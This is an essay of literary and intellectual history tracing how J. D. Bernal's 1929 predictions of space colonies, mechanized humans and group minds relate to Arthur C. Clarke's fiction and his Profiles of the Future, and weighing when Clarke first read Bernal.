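# J. D. Bernal's influence on Arthur C. Clarke and Childhood's End

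## What Bernal predicted in 1929

*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), by J. D. Bernal, is a short book of predictions in six chapters. Bernal, an Irish-born physicist, expected people to settle in space, exchange their bodies for machinery and join their brains into larger minds. The English science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) admired Bernal and thought he was probably the first person to imagine humans and machines combining. Clarke wrote the novel *Childhood's End* (1953), in which alien rulers prepare humanity to join a cosmic mind, and worked with the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

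Bernal was born in 1901, studied physics at Cambridge and became a crystallographer, working out how atoms are arranged in solids from the patterns X-rays make when they pass through. He returned to Cambridge in 1927 as its first lecturer in structural crystallography (Physics World, *J D Bernal*). He had joined the Communist Party in 1923 and later became one of Britain's best-known Marxist scientists, though Verso Books' *Red Scientist* says he wrote his 1929 book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". In *Worldly Devils*, the historian McCray (2015) quotes a *Daily Herald* headline about the book from February 1929, "NO MORE SEX!", which would make Bernal 27 when the book appeared.

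The book belonged to To-day and To-morrow, a series of small volumes about the future that the London firm Kegan Paul published between 1923 and 1931. C. K. Ogden edited the series, which covered subjects from war and politics to clothes and sleep and ran to 110 volumes, according to Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane opened it with *Daedalus*, which predicted that babies would be grown in artificial wombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell answered with the much gloomier *Icarus*. According to Oxford University Press' *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019), the publishers wanted educated readers more than a mass market. Bernal assumed these readers knew the earlier volumes. His future human begins life in Haldane's artificial womb, and he remarks near the end that Haldane's dreams and Russell's doom may both come true.

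### The three enemies

In medieval theology, the world, the flesh and the devil were the three temptations of a Christian soul. Bernal's subtitle calls them "the three enemies of the rational soul", and in chapter 1 he gives each a secular meaning. The World stands for the "massive, unintelligent forces of nature", the material limits within which people live. The Flesh covers animals, plants and above all the human body, with its diseases. The Devil stands for people's own desires and fears, their "imaginations and stupidities".

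Bernal's method comes from the geologist Charles Lyell, who explained the Earth's past by forces still at work in the present. Bernal applies the same principle to the future, which he argues is already contained in the present state of things and the forces now acting on it. Because progress in one field alters progress in the others at rates nobody can foresee, he takes the three struggles one at a time, supposes an advance in each while everything else stays the same, and combines the results in the last two chapters. The chapter on the body therefore describes what surgery might do if people wanted it, and the chapter on the Devil considers whether they will. He also concedes that one unforeseeable discovery could change the whole course of events.

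### Globes in space

In chapter 2, Bernal writes that prediction is on "its surest ground" in the material world, and he starts with his own field. He predicts that once chemists understand the forces between atoms, they will design substances to order, and light, strong fabrics will replace metal. He then describes two difficulties with rockets. A rocket moves by throwing matter backwards, but the molecules of a hot gas fly in every direction, so the engine uses only part of their speed. A large rocket must also carry a mass of gas comparable to its own weight. Bernal hopes that engineers will learn to transmit power to the vessel by radio. He also proposes a ship with acres of metal sails, which sunlight would push as far as the orbit of Neptune.

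Bernal's reason for going into space was energy, whereas earlier writers on space travel had thought about exploring and visiting planets. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a species that learns to live on sunlight away from the planet has far more room to grow. He therefore imagines people living permanently in hollow globes that orbit the Sun, each some ten miles across and built mostly from asteroids and other debris. A thin transparent shell lets in light and keeps in air. Beneath it are a layer that captures solar energy, then stores of oxygen, ice and carbon, then the machinery that regulates air and food. Twenty or thirty thousand people float weightless in the middle, with no more government than a hotel.

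Bernal claims that an interior eight miles across would offer as much usable space as a countryside 150 miles square, allowing fifty feet of air above the ground. His estimate is sound, since a sphere that size has a volume of about 268 cubic miles, and a fifty-foot layer with the same volume would cover about 28,000 square miles, or a square with sides of about 168 miles.

Bernal gives physical reasons for nearly every step up to this point, but fewer for the journey to other stars. He supposes that competition for sunlight and raw material will drive some colony to attempt it, and that the first crew's remote descendants will arrive after hundreds or thousands of years. He says that reaching speeds near that of light is "merely a matter of allowing acceleration to accumulate", and he names no source of energy for the dark stretch between stars. He predicts that people will later rebuild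 the stars themselves as efficient heat engines.

Bernal fully accepts one objection, that life in a globe, without landscape or history, would be dull for people as they are now. To make such a life plausible, he has to assume that their interests will have changed, and this leads him to consider changes to the human body.

### The mechanized human

In chapter 3, Bernal observes that people have remade their surroundings for thousands of years but have hardly altered themselves. He considers natural selection too slow to matter. Better breeding and public health would yield handsome, long-lived members of the same species. Changing the hereditary material, Haldane's favorite idea, might produce new species, but slowly and only within the limits of flesh and blood. Bernal therefore turns to surgery. He argues that clothes and spectacles already work as parts of the body, except that they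 stay outside it. The decisive step comes "when we extend the foreign body into the actual structure of living matter".

Bernal argues for that step on grounds of efficiency. He says that for someone who lives mainly by thinking, the limbs are "mere parasites" that consume nine-tenths of the energy in food, and that modern work demands more senses and more means of control than two eyes and two hands provide.

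Bernal imagines, "rather as a fable", an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck or wears out his body and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive with fresh blood, as Bernal says experimenters had already done with a dog. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so they connect its nerves to apparatus. Because nerve impulses are electrical, Bernal concludes that instruments could send and receive them. He also describes a gentler route, in which surgeons retrain spare nerves to serve new sense organs for radio, infra-red, X-rays or sounds too high for the ear.

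If the first patients found the result tolerable, the operation might become the normal end of an ordinary life. A person would spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" stage, free for dancing, poetry and love-making, then go through an unpleasant "chrysalis" period of surgery and retraining before starting work suited to their new powers. Bernal describes the first form of the finished body as a short, rigid cylinder. The brain floats inside in warm fluid, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside supply its blood. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Jointed appendages like those of a crustacean range from fine manipulators to heavy levers. Other organs repair the rest. Many of the sense organs and limbs are far away and controlled remotely, and several people can take turns using them.

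In 1929 Bernal predicted a mechanized human, a living brain with artificial organs, senses and limbs in place of a body. It would still be the same person who once danced and wrote poetry, and for Bernal that was the whole attraction, since the alternative was death. He did not propose an artificial mind that would replace humans. *Ego Media* points out that he does not imagine anything other than a human brain producing thoughts. The word "cyborg", for an organism with machinery built into its working, was not coined until 1960.

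Bernal raises the obvious objection that very responsive machines outside an unaltered body could provide the same control without surgery. His reply is weak. He grants that the early patients might perform worse than healthy people, then asserts that the natural body must "sooner or later" become the factor that holds humanity back. The objection doesn't defeat the argument from the dying patient, because a man in a cylinder is better off than a dead man. The claim that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" has much less support.

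*The Secret of the Atom*, a review in The Spectator in October 1929, called Bernal's work "a brilliant little book" and suggested that he might have had his tongue slightly in his cheek. The reviewer enjoyed the globes but found the brain in its artificial cylindrical body less convincing than the Grand Lunar, the enormous-brained ruler of the Moon in H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon*.

### The group mind

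The wiring that connects one brain to the world could also connect it to another brain, a second step that Bernal calls "a much more fundamental break". If surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can join it through the device, by wire or radio, to a cell in someone else's brain. At first this would only make cooperative thinking quicker, but the connections would tend to become permanent, until two or more minds "functioned as a dual or multiple organism".

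A group mind is a single mind formed when many individual minds join. Bernal's version, the "compound" mind, is a network of brains with dense connections inside each brain and sparser ones between them, so the members keep some individuality. They soon divide their labor, with some looking after the others and some specializing in sensing, forming a hierarchy that Bernal prefers to call "complex". Ego Media describes the radio link as telepathy, but the word fits the effect only loosely. In Bernal's account, the minds communicate through electrical signals over a connection built by engineers, without any psychic faculty.

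Bernal expects the compound mind to bring two benefits. First, it would outlive its mechanized human members, who might each live three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. Barring a catastrophe, it would go on because older members would pass almost all their memories and feelings into a common stock before death, and new members would take their places. Second, members would no longer be isolated, because they would share feelings and memories directly, in what he calls "a state of ecstasy in the literal sense", that is, of standing outside oneself.

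Bernal argues for the electrical premise but mostly asserts the rest. He gives no reason to think that two connected brains would exchange memories rather than just noise. Ego Media asks how one brain would keep the messages of all the others from drowning each other out, and adds that a dead person whose past thoughts survive cannot thereby think new ones. A New Zealand reviewer made a related complaint in the *Taranaki Daily News* in December 1929. According to *The Man of the Future*, Bernal failed to distinguish the brain from the personality and had no scientific way to deal with the difficulty.

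Bernal is franker about the psychology in chapter 5, where he combines his separate predictions. He argues that mechanized humans would be well suited to space because they need little oxygen or food, and that they could do without the globes altogether. He also thinks only space gives the larger minds enough scope. But joining minds would impair "the very existence of the ego" for the first time, and Bernal admits that he doesn't know how a member's own personality and the shared one would reach a balance. He also doesn't know whether the groups would merge into a single intelligence or multiply and come into conflict. He leans toward the second outcome because of the distances in space, though better communications might favor the first.

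### Into light

The last stage takes up only the closing paragraphs of chapter 3. Scientists learn to make living matter and then to improve it. They use the new life for human purposes and let it evolve freely only in experiments. Manufactured tissue gradually takes over the brain's lesser functions, including memory and reflexes. The brain itself spreads out into separate groups of cells joined by long connections, so every part is easy to reach and replace. Bernal maintains that even a synthetic substitute for a brain cell "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

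In this way, none of the original body has to survive, yet nobody has died and no rival has taken over. The new life "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". The remark that Bernal imagined no thinking thing except the human brain is true of the man in the cylinder but needs qualifying here, because synthetic parts end up doing the thinking, as replacements within a mind that began as human. This account depends on Bernal's claim about continuity, for which he offers no argument.

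Bernal then imagines a humanity that has become "completely etherealized". The close-knit organism becomes masses of atoms in space that communicate by radiation, and ultimately, perhaps, turns "entirely into light". He allows that consciousness may end there, and admits that nobody can yet see whether this would be "an end or a beginning". This is the least supported idea in the book, because he names no process that would cause the change and no means by which light could think.

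### Humanizers and mechanizers

Bernal treats the mind's own resistance to these changes, the Devil of his title, as the hardest of the three enemies. In chapter 4 he considers whether specialization or the complexity of nature might stall science, and thinks that better organization and better theory could cope with both. He worries more about desire, because psychology might teach people to satisfy their ordinary wants so completely that they would settle into a pleasant, static life of eating, friendship, love and song. He hopes instead that people freed from inner conflict would turn outwards and transform the universe, but he relies on then-recent Freudian theory for this, and the evidence does not fully support his hope.

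Bernal also considers disgust at the bodily changes. He says readers may already have felt it, and "I have felt it myself in imagining them." In his view, as change speeds up, the emotional reaction against it grows more violent, but the change also gives more power to the people who bring it about. So far these "mechanists" have always won, but they would lose if revulsion ever grew faster than their power.

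Bernal's third possibility is that neither side wins and the human race splits. He calls this dimorphism, the biological term for two distinct forms within one species. The humanizers would develop "a fully-balanced humanity" on the old pattern while the mechanizers went "groping unsteadily beyond it".

In chapter 6, Bernal gives his general scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance, a figure he does not derive from anything. He then argues both sides of whether humanity will split. Earlier aristocracies never broke away for good, he says, because they differed only superficially from everyone else and their advantages spread. A scientific elite, perhaps a tenth of the population, could become fundamentally different once its members had altered their bodies. But science needs factories, routine workers and a steady supply of talent from every class, and scientists are emotionally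 conventional people who would be shocked at the idea of abandoning mankind. He thinks these restraints hold for now but will weaken. Scientific corporations might become almost as independent as states. In a future Soviet state, safe from attack, scientific institutions "would in fact gradually become the government", and their members would come to identify with science more than with humanity.

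Bernal writes that if altered and unaltered humans had to share one world, the better organized would be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others". Colonizing space could prevent this. The altered humans would leave and the old kind would keep the Earth, which would become "a human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants would not realize they were there for observation and experiment. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* finds an "ominous appeal" in the arrangement, which it describes as a reservation for the homeloving while the adventurous depart. That description is gentler than Bernal's original, in which scientists would also have psychological and physiological means of keeping the masses in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time ordinary people noticed that something terrible had happened, they would be unable to do anything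 about it.

Bernal says this prospect "should please both sides", since one gets knowledge and the other gets the good life on Earth, but he then doubts that it will. He thinks people do not really want a probable future and that even the least religious keep in mind some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe without their help. He ends by asking whether people who can at last foresee the results of their actions will turn away from a future that offends their earliest desires or change those desires.

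## What Clarke said about Bernal, and when he knew the book

Clarke's earliest known dated remark about *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* is from 1962, thirty-three years after the book appeared and nine years after *Childhood's End*. His later praise of Bernal does not by itself show that he had read the book when he wrote the novel.

### Clarke's dated statements

The 1962 remark is in *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke's book about the limits of technology. In an April 1999 foreword, reproduced in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), Clarke recalled that the book began in 1961 as a series of essays for *Playboy* and that he collected them the following year. He mentions Bernal in chapter 18, "The Obsolescence of Man". After discussing machines that might replace people, Clarke turns to the idea that machines might combine with people, which he says many find even more horrifying.

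Fehlinger (2001) copied out the passage from the 1963 edition in *Re*, a message to an internet mailing list. Clarke writes that he does not know who first had the idea, but suggests "probably the physicist J. D. Bernal". He calls the 1929 book "an extraordinary book of scientific predictions" and summarizes its case for the mechanized human. In a parenthesis he gives Bernal's age as sixty and wonders whether Bernal still remembers this "youthful indiscretion" and, if so, how he regards it. Bernal turned sixty in May 1961, so Clarke probably wrote the sentence while he was working on the essays. Clarke uses "indiscretion" to joke about how an eminent scientist might regard his early work, and "extraordinary" to give his own opinion of the book.

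In this passage, Clarke says only that Bernal was probably first with the idea of the mechanized human. He does not say that he got the idea from Bernal, and he does not mention the globes in space, the group mind or the splitting of humanity.

A second recommendation is harder to trace. In December 2018 a blogger reviewing Bernal's book wrote that Clarke "so strongly recommended" it in *Report on Planet Three and Other Speculations* that they had to read it that night, but did not quote Clarke or name the essay. According to Author Wars' *Report on Planet Three and Other Speculations*, a catalogue entry, the collection came out in 1972 with a preface signed in January 1971, and most of its essays were reprints to which Clarke added short notes. The essay may be "Haldane and Space", which Author Wars' *Haldane and Space* dates to 1968 and lists among the contents. Clarke's later writing shows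 that he associated Haldane with Bernal, so an essay on one could easily have led him to the other, but this is a guess. The blogger's report supports only the conclusion that Clarke recommended the book in print by about 1972.

Clarke's clearest later statement about Bernal's book is in *Galactic gadgetry* (Times Higher Education, 1995), his review of *Haldane's Daedalus Revisited*, a new edition of Haldane's book with commentaries by other scientists. Clarke wrote that most of the To-day and To-morrow volumes were by then forgotten. He called Bernal's "the most remarkable and far-seeing" of them and said that it "went on to inspire legions of science-fiction writers", but did not say whether it had inspired him.

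This compliment deserves some weight because Clarke had no need to make it. He was reviewing Haldane, whom he described as having "the finest and most wide-ranging intellect I have ever encountered". He put Bernal's book first for foresight, even though he thought *Daedalus* and Russell's *Icarus* had probably made the greater impact in their day.

### Two endorsements without dates

Publishers give two warmer quotations from Clarke, both without a date or source. On Verso's page for Bernal's book, Clarke calls it "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". Andrew Brown's biography *J. D. Bernal: The Sage of Science* (2005) cites the phrase from *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, a collection of Clarke's essays. The collection reprints work from several decades, including the 1940s, so its date is little help in working out when Clarke wrote the words. Their first printing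 has not been identified. An essay from the 1940s would prove that Clarke knew the book before *Childhood's End*, but one from the 1960s would not.

Clarke's other endorsement, on Penguin Random House's page for the 2018 edition of Bernal's book, is much stronger. He calls the book "perhaps the most remarkable attempt to predict the future of scientific possibility" and says that rereading it astonished him by revealing "how many of my own concepts and ideas I really owe to Bernal".

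If the quotation is genuine, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, this is Clarke's broadest admission of debt. But he names no concept, so it is unclear whether he meant space colonies, mechanized humans, the group mind or something else. He may also have overstated the debt, since writers tend to be generous when they endorse books.

Clarke could owe his ideas to the book only if he had encountered it, or someone else's version of it, before he formed them. His astonishment suggests that he had absorbed some of Bernal's ideas and forgotten where they came from. That makes an early first reading more likely, but it could have been in the 1930s or the 1950s.

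The second reading may have followed the book's return to print. In 1962 Clarke described it as long out of print. The Jonathan Cape edition is dated 1970 on its title page, and David Darling's online encyclopedia lists an American second edition from 1969. In his 1995 review, Clarke dated the reprint to 1968, the date at the end of Bernal's new foreword, so he had probably seen the new edition. A publisher reissuing the book would also have had an obvious reason to ask him for a quotation.

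### Bernal's view in 1968

Clarke had asked in jest whether Bernal remembered the book, and Bernal's foreword shows that he remembered it very well. It was the first he wrote, and he expressed "a great attachment to it" because it held the seeds of ideas he had developed throughout his scientific life. He thought it still had "validity in its own right". He does not mention Clarke, and nothing suggests that he was answering him.

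Most of the two-page foreword describes what had changed since Bernal wrote the book. He had written it before the discovery of atomic fission, and he says that energy supplies had grown far more than he predicted. Rockets had made space travel real. He adds the laser and the electronic computer to the triumphs of physics, but ranks the double-helix structure of DNA above everything else in modern science.

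He says his chapter on the Devil "remains the most important", though he now finds its language too Freudian. He thinks the closing chapters "need most alteration and real predictive power", and he hopes that research on animal behavior will help with that.

Bernal neither withdraws nor defends the mechanized human and the group mind. He does report that memory "now appears to have a chemical basis", which bears on the group mind. If the brain stores memories chemically, the electrical links he had proposed between brains would need some way to read memories out of one brain and write them into another, and Bernal does not discuss how that might work. He mentions the computer only as equipment for guidance and communications. Even in 1968 he does not mention the successor machine, the artificial mind that replaces humans, which Clarke had discussed alongside Bernal's idea in 1962.

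### What Clarke knew before *Childhood's End*

The first dated connection between the two men is from 1951, when Haldane agreed to replace Bernal as a lecturer at the British Interplanetary Society. Clarke was chairman of the society, which promoted space travel. In his 1995 review, he recalled persuading Haldane to speak on 7 April about the biological problems of space flight. Clarke wrote that Haldane accepted at very short notice and said it was his duty because Bernal "had just let us down".

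Clarke was recalling this after forty-four years, and his memory for dates was not always reliable. He also misdated a lecture by the historian Arnold Toynbee that had influenced him. But letters from the time support the main outline. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry *Clarke, Arthur C* describes seven letters from March to May 1951, which cover the arrangements for Haldane's talk and, in two of them, spacesuit design. The entry's description does not mention Bernal, so the story of his withdrawal rests on Clarke's word.

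If the story is true, Clarke knew by the spring of 1951 that Bernal was someone who might speak to an audience of space enthusiasts, but it doesn't show whether Clarke had read the book. The society could well have wanted Bernal because he had proposed settling in space. But he was also a famous physicist, based in London, who had lectured on the physical basis of life, and the society could have invited him for that reason alone if it wanted a talk on biology in space. Clarke does not say what Bernal was going to talk about.

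Clarke's 1962 joke is slight evidence against the first explanation. If Bernal had agreed to speak because of his 1929 book, Clarke would have had little reason to wonder eleven years later whether Bernal remembered it. Clarke may also have known the book for some time by 1962, since he says in the joke that he "sometimes" wonders about this, which would be odd if he had only just found it.

Clarke could still have discovered Bernal's book late, or gone back to it, while researching *Profiles*. He was looking through old forecasts from Bernal's period for mistaken predictions. He found one, a scientist's 1926 dismissal of Moon rockets, in the public library in Colombo, Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where he had moved in the 1950s.

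Clarke's earlier writing does not establish when he first knew Bernal's book. "The Challenge of the Spaceship", a lecture on why humanity should go into space that he published in December 1946, would have been a natural place to acknowledge Bernal. Its best-documented influences are Toynbee and two writers of fiction, Olaf Stapledon and C. S. Lewis, and no mention of Bernal in it is known. Even confirming that the lecture does not mention him would prove little, because Clarke could have known the book and had no use for it there.

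The correspondence with Haldane is a better place to look. Archives Hub's *Arthur C Clarke and J B S Haldane Correspondence* lists copies of letters from 1951 and from 1962 to 1964, held at University College London. Clarke presumably had to explain in March or April 1951 why he suddenly needed a speaker. If he also mentioned what he had wanted from Bernal, the letter could show whether he knew Bernal's book two years before *Childhood's End* came out.

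On the present evidence, Clarke had certainly read the book, or at least knew its argument, by 1962, and he had probably known it for some time. He could plausibly have known it before 1953, given his interests and his admitted debt to Bernal, but nobody has yet produced a document that shows he did.

### Debt, indirect influence and resemblance

Because the date is uncertain, a likeness between Bernal and Clarke can mean several things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

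An acknowledged debt is a specific idea that Clarke himself credits to Bernal in print. The mechanized human qualifies because of the passage in *Profiles*, although Clarke says only that Bernal was probably the first to think of it. None of Clarke's known statements about Bernal mentions the group mind, so it does not qualify. The sentence about owing "concepts and ideas" doesn't change this, because it doesn't identify any particular idea. A credit given in 1962 explains an earlier story only if Clarke already knew the idea when he wrote the story.

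Indirect influence means that Bernal's idea reached Clarke through another writer, such as Stapledon, so Clarke need not have read Bernal's book. To prove it, we would need a letter, an acknowledgement or equally firm evidence that the other writer took the idea from Bernal, and we would also have to show that Clarke took it from that writer. If the other writer already had the idea before 1929, it did not come from Bernal's book.

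Clarke's comment about "legions" of inspired science-fiction writers makes such routes likely, but it also makes any single one harder to isolate. A letter Clarke received from Haldane in 1964 illustrates the difficulty. Haldane had woken from a cancer operation with three tubes in him, and he joked that, judging from some science fiction, this was a foretaste of a future in which gadgets would be attached to what little remained of our natural bodies. This was close to Bernal's mechanized human, and Haldane had known of Bernal's work for decades, yet he associated the idea with science fiction in general.

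A resemblance is a likeness between two texts that nobody has shown to come from one writer's influence on the other. Comparing the texts is enough to establish it, and even a striking resemblance may not be a borrowing. For example, Bernal's method of treating one field at a time resembles Clarke's in *Profiles*. Introducing the book, Clarke explains that where two possible advances conflict, "I have described each possibility as if the other did not exist." He knew Bernal's book by then, so he could have borrowed the method. But he gives his own reason for it, which is that perfect communications would make people travel less and effortless travel would make them communicate less, and anyone writing a book of forecasts might think of the same solution. Bernal also went on to combine his separate predictions, while Clarke let his contradict each other.

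To show that a resemblance like this probably reflects Bernal's influence, a critic would need to establish that Clarke had the opportunity to borrow and that the shared feature is too unusual to come from a common source or from chance. Clarke certainly had the opportunity when he wrote *Profiles*, but it is only plausible that he had it when he wrote *Childhood's End*, so the argument for the novel depends more on the details of the resemblance.

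## Brains in machines in Profiles of the Future and 2001

Clarke credits Bernal late in "The Obsolescence of Man", chapter 18 of *Profiles of the Future*. The chapter is mostly about machines that will replace people, and it reuses an article from the July 1961 issue of *Playboy*.

Clarke revised *Profiles of the Future* in 1973, 1982 and 1999, so a passage in a recent copy may not have been in the 1962 edition. Arsov reproduces long extracts from the 1999 text and notes many differences from the first edition, but he misses some. For example, he has no note on a remark in chapter 18 about the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A passage without a note may therefore still be a later addition.

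### Replacing people and combining with them

Clarke starts with an argument from the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn that tool use shaped the bodies and brains of apes over time. Apes that picked up sticks and stones did better if they walked upright and had skillful hands. Clarke sums this up by saying that "tools invented man". The ape-men who first used tools were eventually replaced by their own descendants, and Clarke expects humans to be replaced too, this time by the tools themselves.

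Clarke admits that the idea of successor machines is old, and traces it through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* back to the myth of Daedalus. He rightly leaves Bernal off this list, because Bernal's book has no successor machines.

Clarke then answers the objection that a machine can do only what its programmers planned. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who thought that even if people could in principle understand a machine's behavior, they might take years to do so, and their criticism would by then be useless. Clarke concludes that even machines less intelligent than people "might escape from our control by sheer speed of operation". He also credits the mathematician Alan Turing with showing how thinking machines might be built, says that Turing shot himself soon afterwards, and draws a moral from this. Robinson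 (1999), in *Space-age Odysseus*, points out that Turing took cyanide, after a prosecution for homosexuality and forced hormone treatment, and that his ideas about machines had little to do with his death.

The next part of the chapter, on the weaknesses of living bodies, is closer to Bernal. Clarke calls the eye "a lousy camera". He says that people urgently need senses for radio waves and radioactivity, which no animal is known to have, and that the body uses so much energy rebuilding itself that it is surprising any is left for thinking. Bernal had also wanted a sense for radio, and had complained that the limbs wasted energy a thinker could use. But Bernal was justifying surgery on people, while Clarke is arguing that people will lose to machines. In support, Clarke cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient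 than living ones.

Bernal also thought that conditions in space would suit mechanized humans better than organic ones. Clarke similarly thinks that only "creatures of metal and plastic" can conquer space, and that the dullards may stay on Earth while genius flourishes elsewhere. This closely resembles Bernal's division of humanity, except that machines replace the altered humans. Clarke had Bernal's book in mind when he wrote the chapter, but he does not credit Bernal with these ideas, so they are resemblances rather than confirmed borrowings.

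Clarke comes to machines that "may combine with us" only after all this, and there he gives Bernal qualified credit. This is the acknowledgment of debt that Fehlinger copied from the 1963 edition. In the 1999 text, Clarke replaces his joke about Bernal's "youthful indiscretion" with the news that the book was reprinted "after considerable bullying from me". He evidently cared enough about the book to campaign for it, though he does not say whom he bullied.

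Clarke then adds a more recent word, "cyborg", which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline had coined at a New York state hospital. A man in an iron lung would count as one, but Clarke is more interested in temporary unions, in which a person could "become a spaceship or a submarine or a TV network" and then move on to another machine. He compares the pleasure to driving a racing car. The media theorist McLuhan (1965) quoted the passage in December 1965 in *Alarums in a Brave New World*, a review of a book about cyborgs, so it is older than the first revision of Clarke's book.

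Bernal had partly anticipated this idea, since his mechanized humans could operate distant limbs and sense organs and take turns with them. But the operation that mechanized them was irreversible. Clarke's version leaves open the possibility of going back, and he wants it for excitement as well as efficiency.

Clarke doubts that the partnership would last. He thinks the organic part would eventually become such a hindrance that it would have to go, and says there would be "nothing to regret" in this. Bernal also expected the last of the original brain to disappear, but he insisted that the same consciousness would continue. Clarke does not promise this, and although he credits Bernal with a way for people to survive, he ends the chapter by accepting that they will not. He asks why our species should be immortal when no individual is, borrows Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between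 the animal and the superhuman, and says that to have been that rope would be "a noble purpose".

Just before this, Clarke grants that most people would hate to end up as a "pampered specimen in some biological museum", even one the size of the Earth. Bernal had suggested that the Earth might become a human zoo. The similarity makes borrowing plausible, but Clarke's curators are machines and he does not mention Bernal's zoo.

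### Leaving the flesh

Clarke had already described the mechanized human in chapter 17, "Brain and Body". He begins with the possibility of slowing or preventing aging. If that fails, he says, we could replace our bodies before they fall apart, perhaps with machines. The brain might live much longer than the body. As evidence he cites Russian surgeons who kept a dog's head alive mechanically for some days, and he says he would be surprised if they had not tried it with a human.

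Clarke then considers whether a brain without a body would be bored. He answers that we already experience the world at a distance. When you touch something, your brain is about three feet from your fingertips, and you would not notice if the distance were three thousand miles, because radio waves could cover it faster than a nerve impulse travels along your arm. He concludes that a brain linked by wire or radio to suitable organs could have any experience, real or imaginary, and could move its attention at once to any place with a sense organ.

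The speed comparison is right. Radio waves cross three thousand miles in about 16 milliseconds, and a fast nerve impulse takes roughly that long to travel three feet. But the signal would have to travel both ways, and the delay would become obvious at greater distances, as Clarke says elsewhere in the book about conversations between planets. A person on Earth with eyes on Mars would see everything at least three minutes late.

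Nearly all of this is in Bernal's third chapter, including the experiment on a dog, the links by wire or radio and the remote sense organs. Clarke also describes the change in a similar way. Bernal used the image of a larva and a chrysalis, and Clarke imagines "a second and more portentous adolescence" in which people say goodbye to the flesh. He expects those who have made the change to pity those who have not.

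Clarke does not name Bernal in this passage, but in the 1999 text of chapter 18 he describes Bernal's idea as "already mentioned in the last chapter", and so credits him with the brain in chapter 17 too. Fehlinger left some words out of his copy of the 1963 edition at that point, presumably these, so the brain was probably in chapter 17 from the beginning. Its original wording is less certain, because Arsov lists no differences for this chapter. At least one phrase must be later, because Clarke dates the experiments on dogs to "more than half a century ago", and Soviet scientists carried them out in the 1920s, less than forty years before the first edition.

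Clarke also suggests a limit of about a thousand years for a continuous human life, because a brain might eventually fill up with memories. Bernal gave the same upper figure for his mechanized humans, but such a round number doesn't prove that Clarke took it from him. Bernal relied on the group mind to get past the limit, while Clarke leaves it out and proposes his own idea.

### People stored as patterns

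That idea comes from *The City and the Stars* (1956), Clarke's novel about Diaspar, a closed city a billion years in the future. He quotes the novel at the end of chapter 17 of *Profiles of the Future*. An old tutor, Jeserac, explains that a human being is defined by a pattern, and that the material used to record it does not matter. The people of Diaspar learned to store these patterns and to make new bodies from them. When Jeserac is ready to leave his present life, he will delete the memories he does not want and walk into the Hall of Creation, where his body and consciousness will end. Perhaps a hundred thousand years later he will wake in another body, and his memories will return as he grows up. Only one citizen in a hundred is alive at any time.

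Bernal's scheme preserves a living brain and gives it a mechanical body, while Diaspar destroys the brain and later grows a complete new person of flesh and blood. Jeserac expects his consciousness to stop for a very long time, so it is debatable whether the man who wakes up is Jeserac or a copy who remembers being him. Bernal tried to avoid that difficulty by replacing the brain gradually, so that consciousness never stops.

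Both schemes include the idea that a person can outlast the matter he is made of, but the resemblance is loose. Clarke presents his scheme as his own suggestion, and nothing in it depends on Bernal's work.

The same novel contains Vanamonde, an artificial mind with no body. Clarke first used the character in an earlier version of the story, *Against the Fall of Night*, published in 1948. So he was writing about minds without bodies fourteen years before his earliest known mention of Bernal.

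### The makers of the monolith

The closest match in Clarke's fiction is the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Intelligent aliens visited Earth three million years ago, experimented on its animals and left a black monolith buried on the Moon. Clarke explains in chapter 37 what became of them. They began as flesh and blood. Once their machines were better than their bodies, they moved first their brains and then their thoughts alone into metal and plastic. They no longer needed to build spaceships because they "were spaceships". Later they learned to store knowledge in the structure of space itself and became "creatures of radiation, free at last from the tyranny of matter".

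Bernal had described the same sequence in 1929, ending with a humanity that perhaps turns "entirely into light". In both versions, a living brain runs a machine at an intermediate stage, and the final stage is radiation. A writer who only wanted godlike aliens could have left out either stage.

Clarke handles the transitions differently. Bernal's people stay alive as their parts are replaced one by one, but Clarke's aliens transfer themselves and leave behind empty shells that twitch and crumble into rust. Bernal did not know whether consciousness would survive the change to light, whereas Clarke's aliens become lords of the galaxy and continue to watch over their old experiments. They do not form a group mind, at least in this account.

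Clarke had set out the same steps five chapters earlier, when the astronaut David Bowman reads about scientific debates on what aliens might be like. Some thinkers argue that advanced beings would replace their bodies with metal and plastic, and that the brain might survive for a while as "the last remnant of the organic body". In *Profiles*, Clarke had summarized Bernal as saying that the brain might be all that was left of "man's original organic body". Clarke doesn't name the thinkers in the novel, but the wording is so close that he was very probably reusing his own summary of Bernal.

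The final step is harder to attribute. In the novel, Clarke assigns the idea of mind without matter to "mystically inclined biologists" influenced by religion. In *Profiles* he had assigned it to mystics, and joked that an unimaginative person like himself would rather avoid the subject. He did not credit Bernal in either passage, so he may not have thought of the idea as Bernal's. He could also have found it in George Bernard Shaw's play *Back to Methuselah* (1921), which looks forward to a time when people have given up their bodies and only thought remains. Clarke had already written about bodiless minds himself, with Vanamonde and the Overmind of *Childhood's End*. The order of the stages is stronger evidence of Bernal's influence than the final step to radiation.

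Unlike Bernal, Clarke also gives a reason to think the brain is unnecessary. In the novel, the existence of conscious computers has supposedly proved that consciousness does not need a brain. That would show that a machine can have a mind, but not that a particular person would survive being moved into one.

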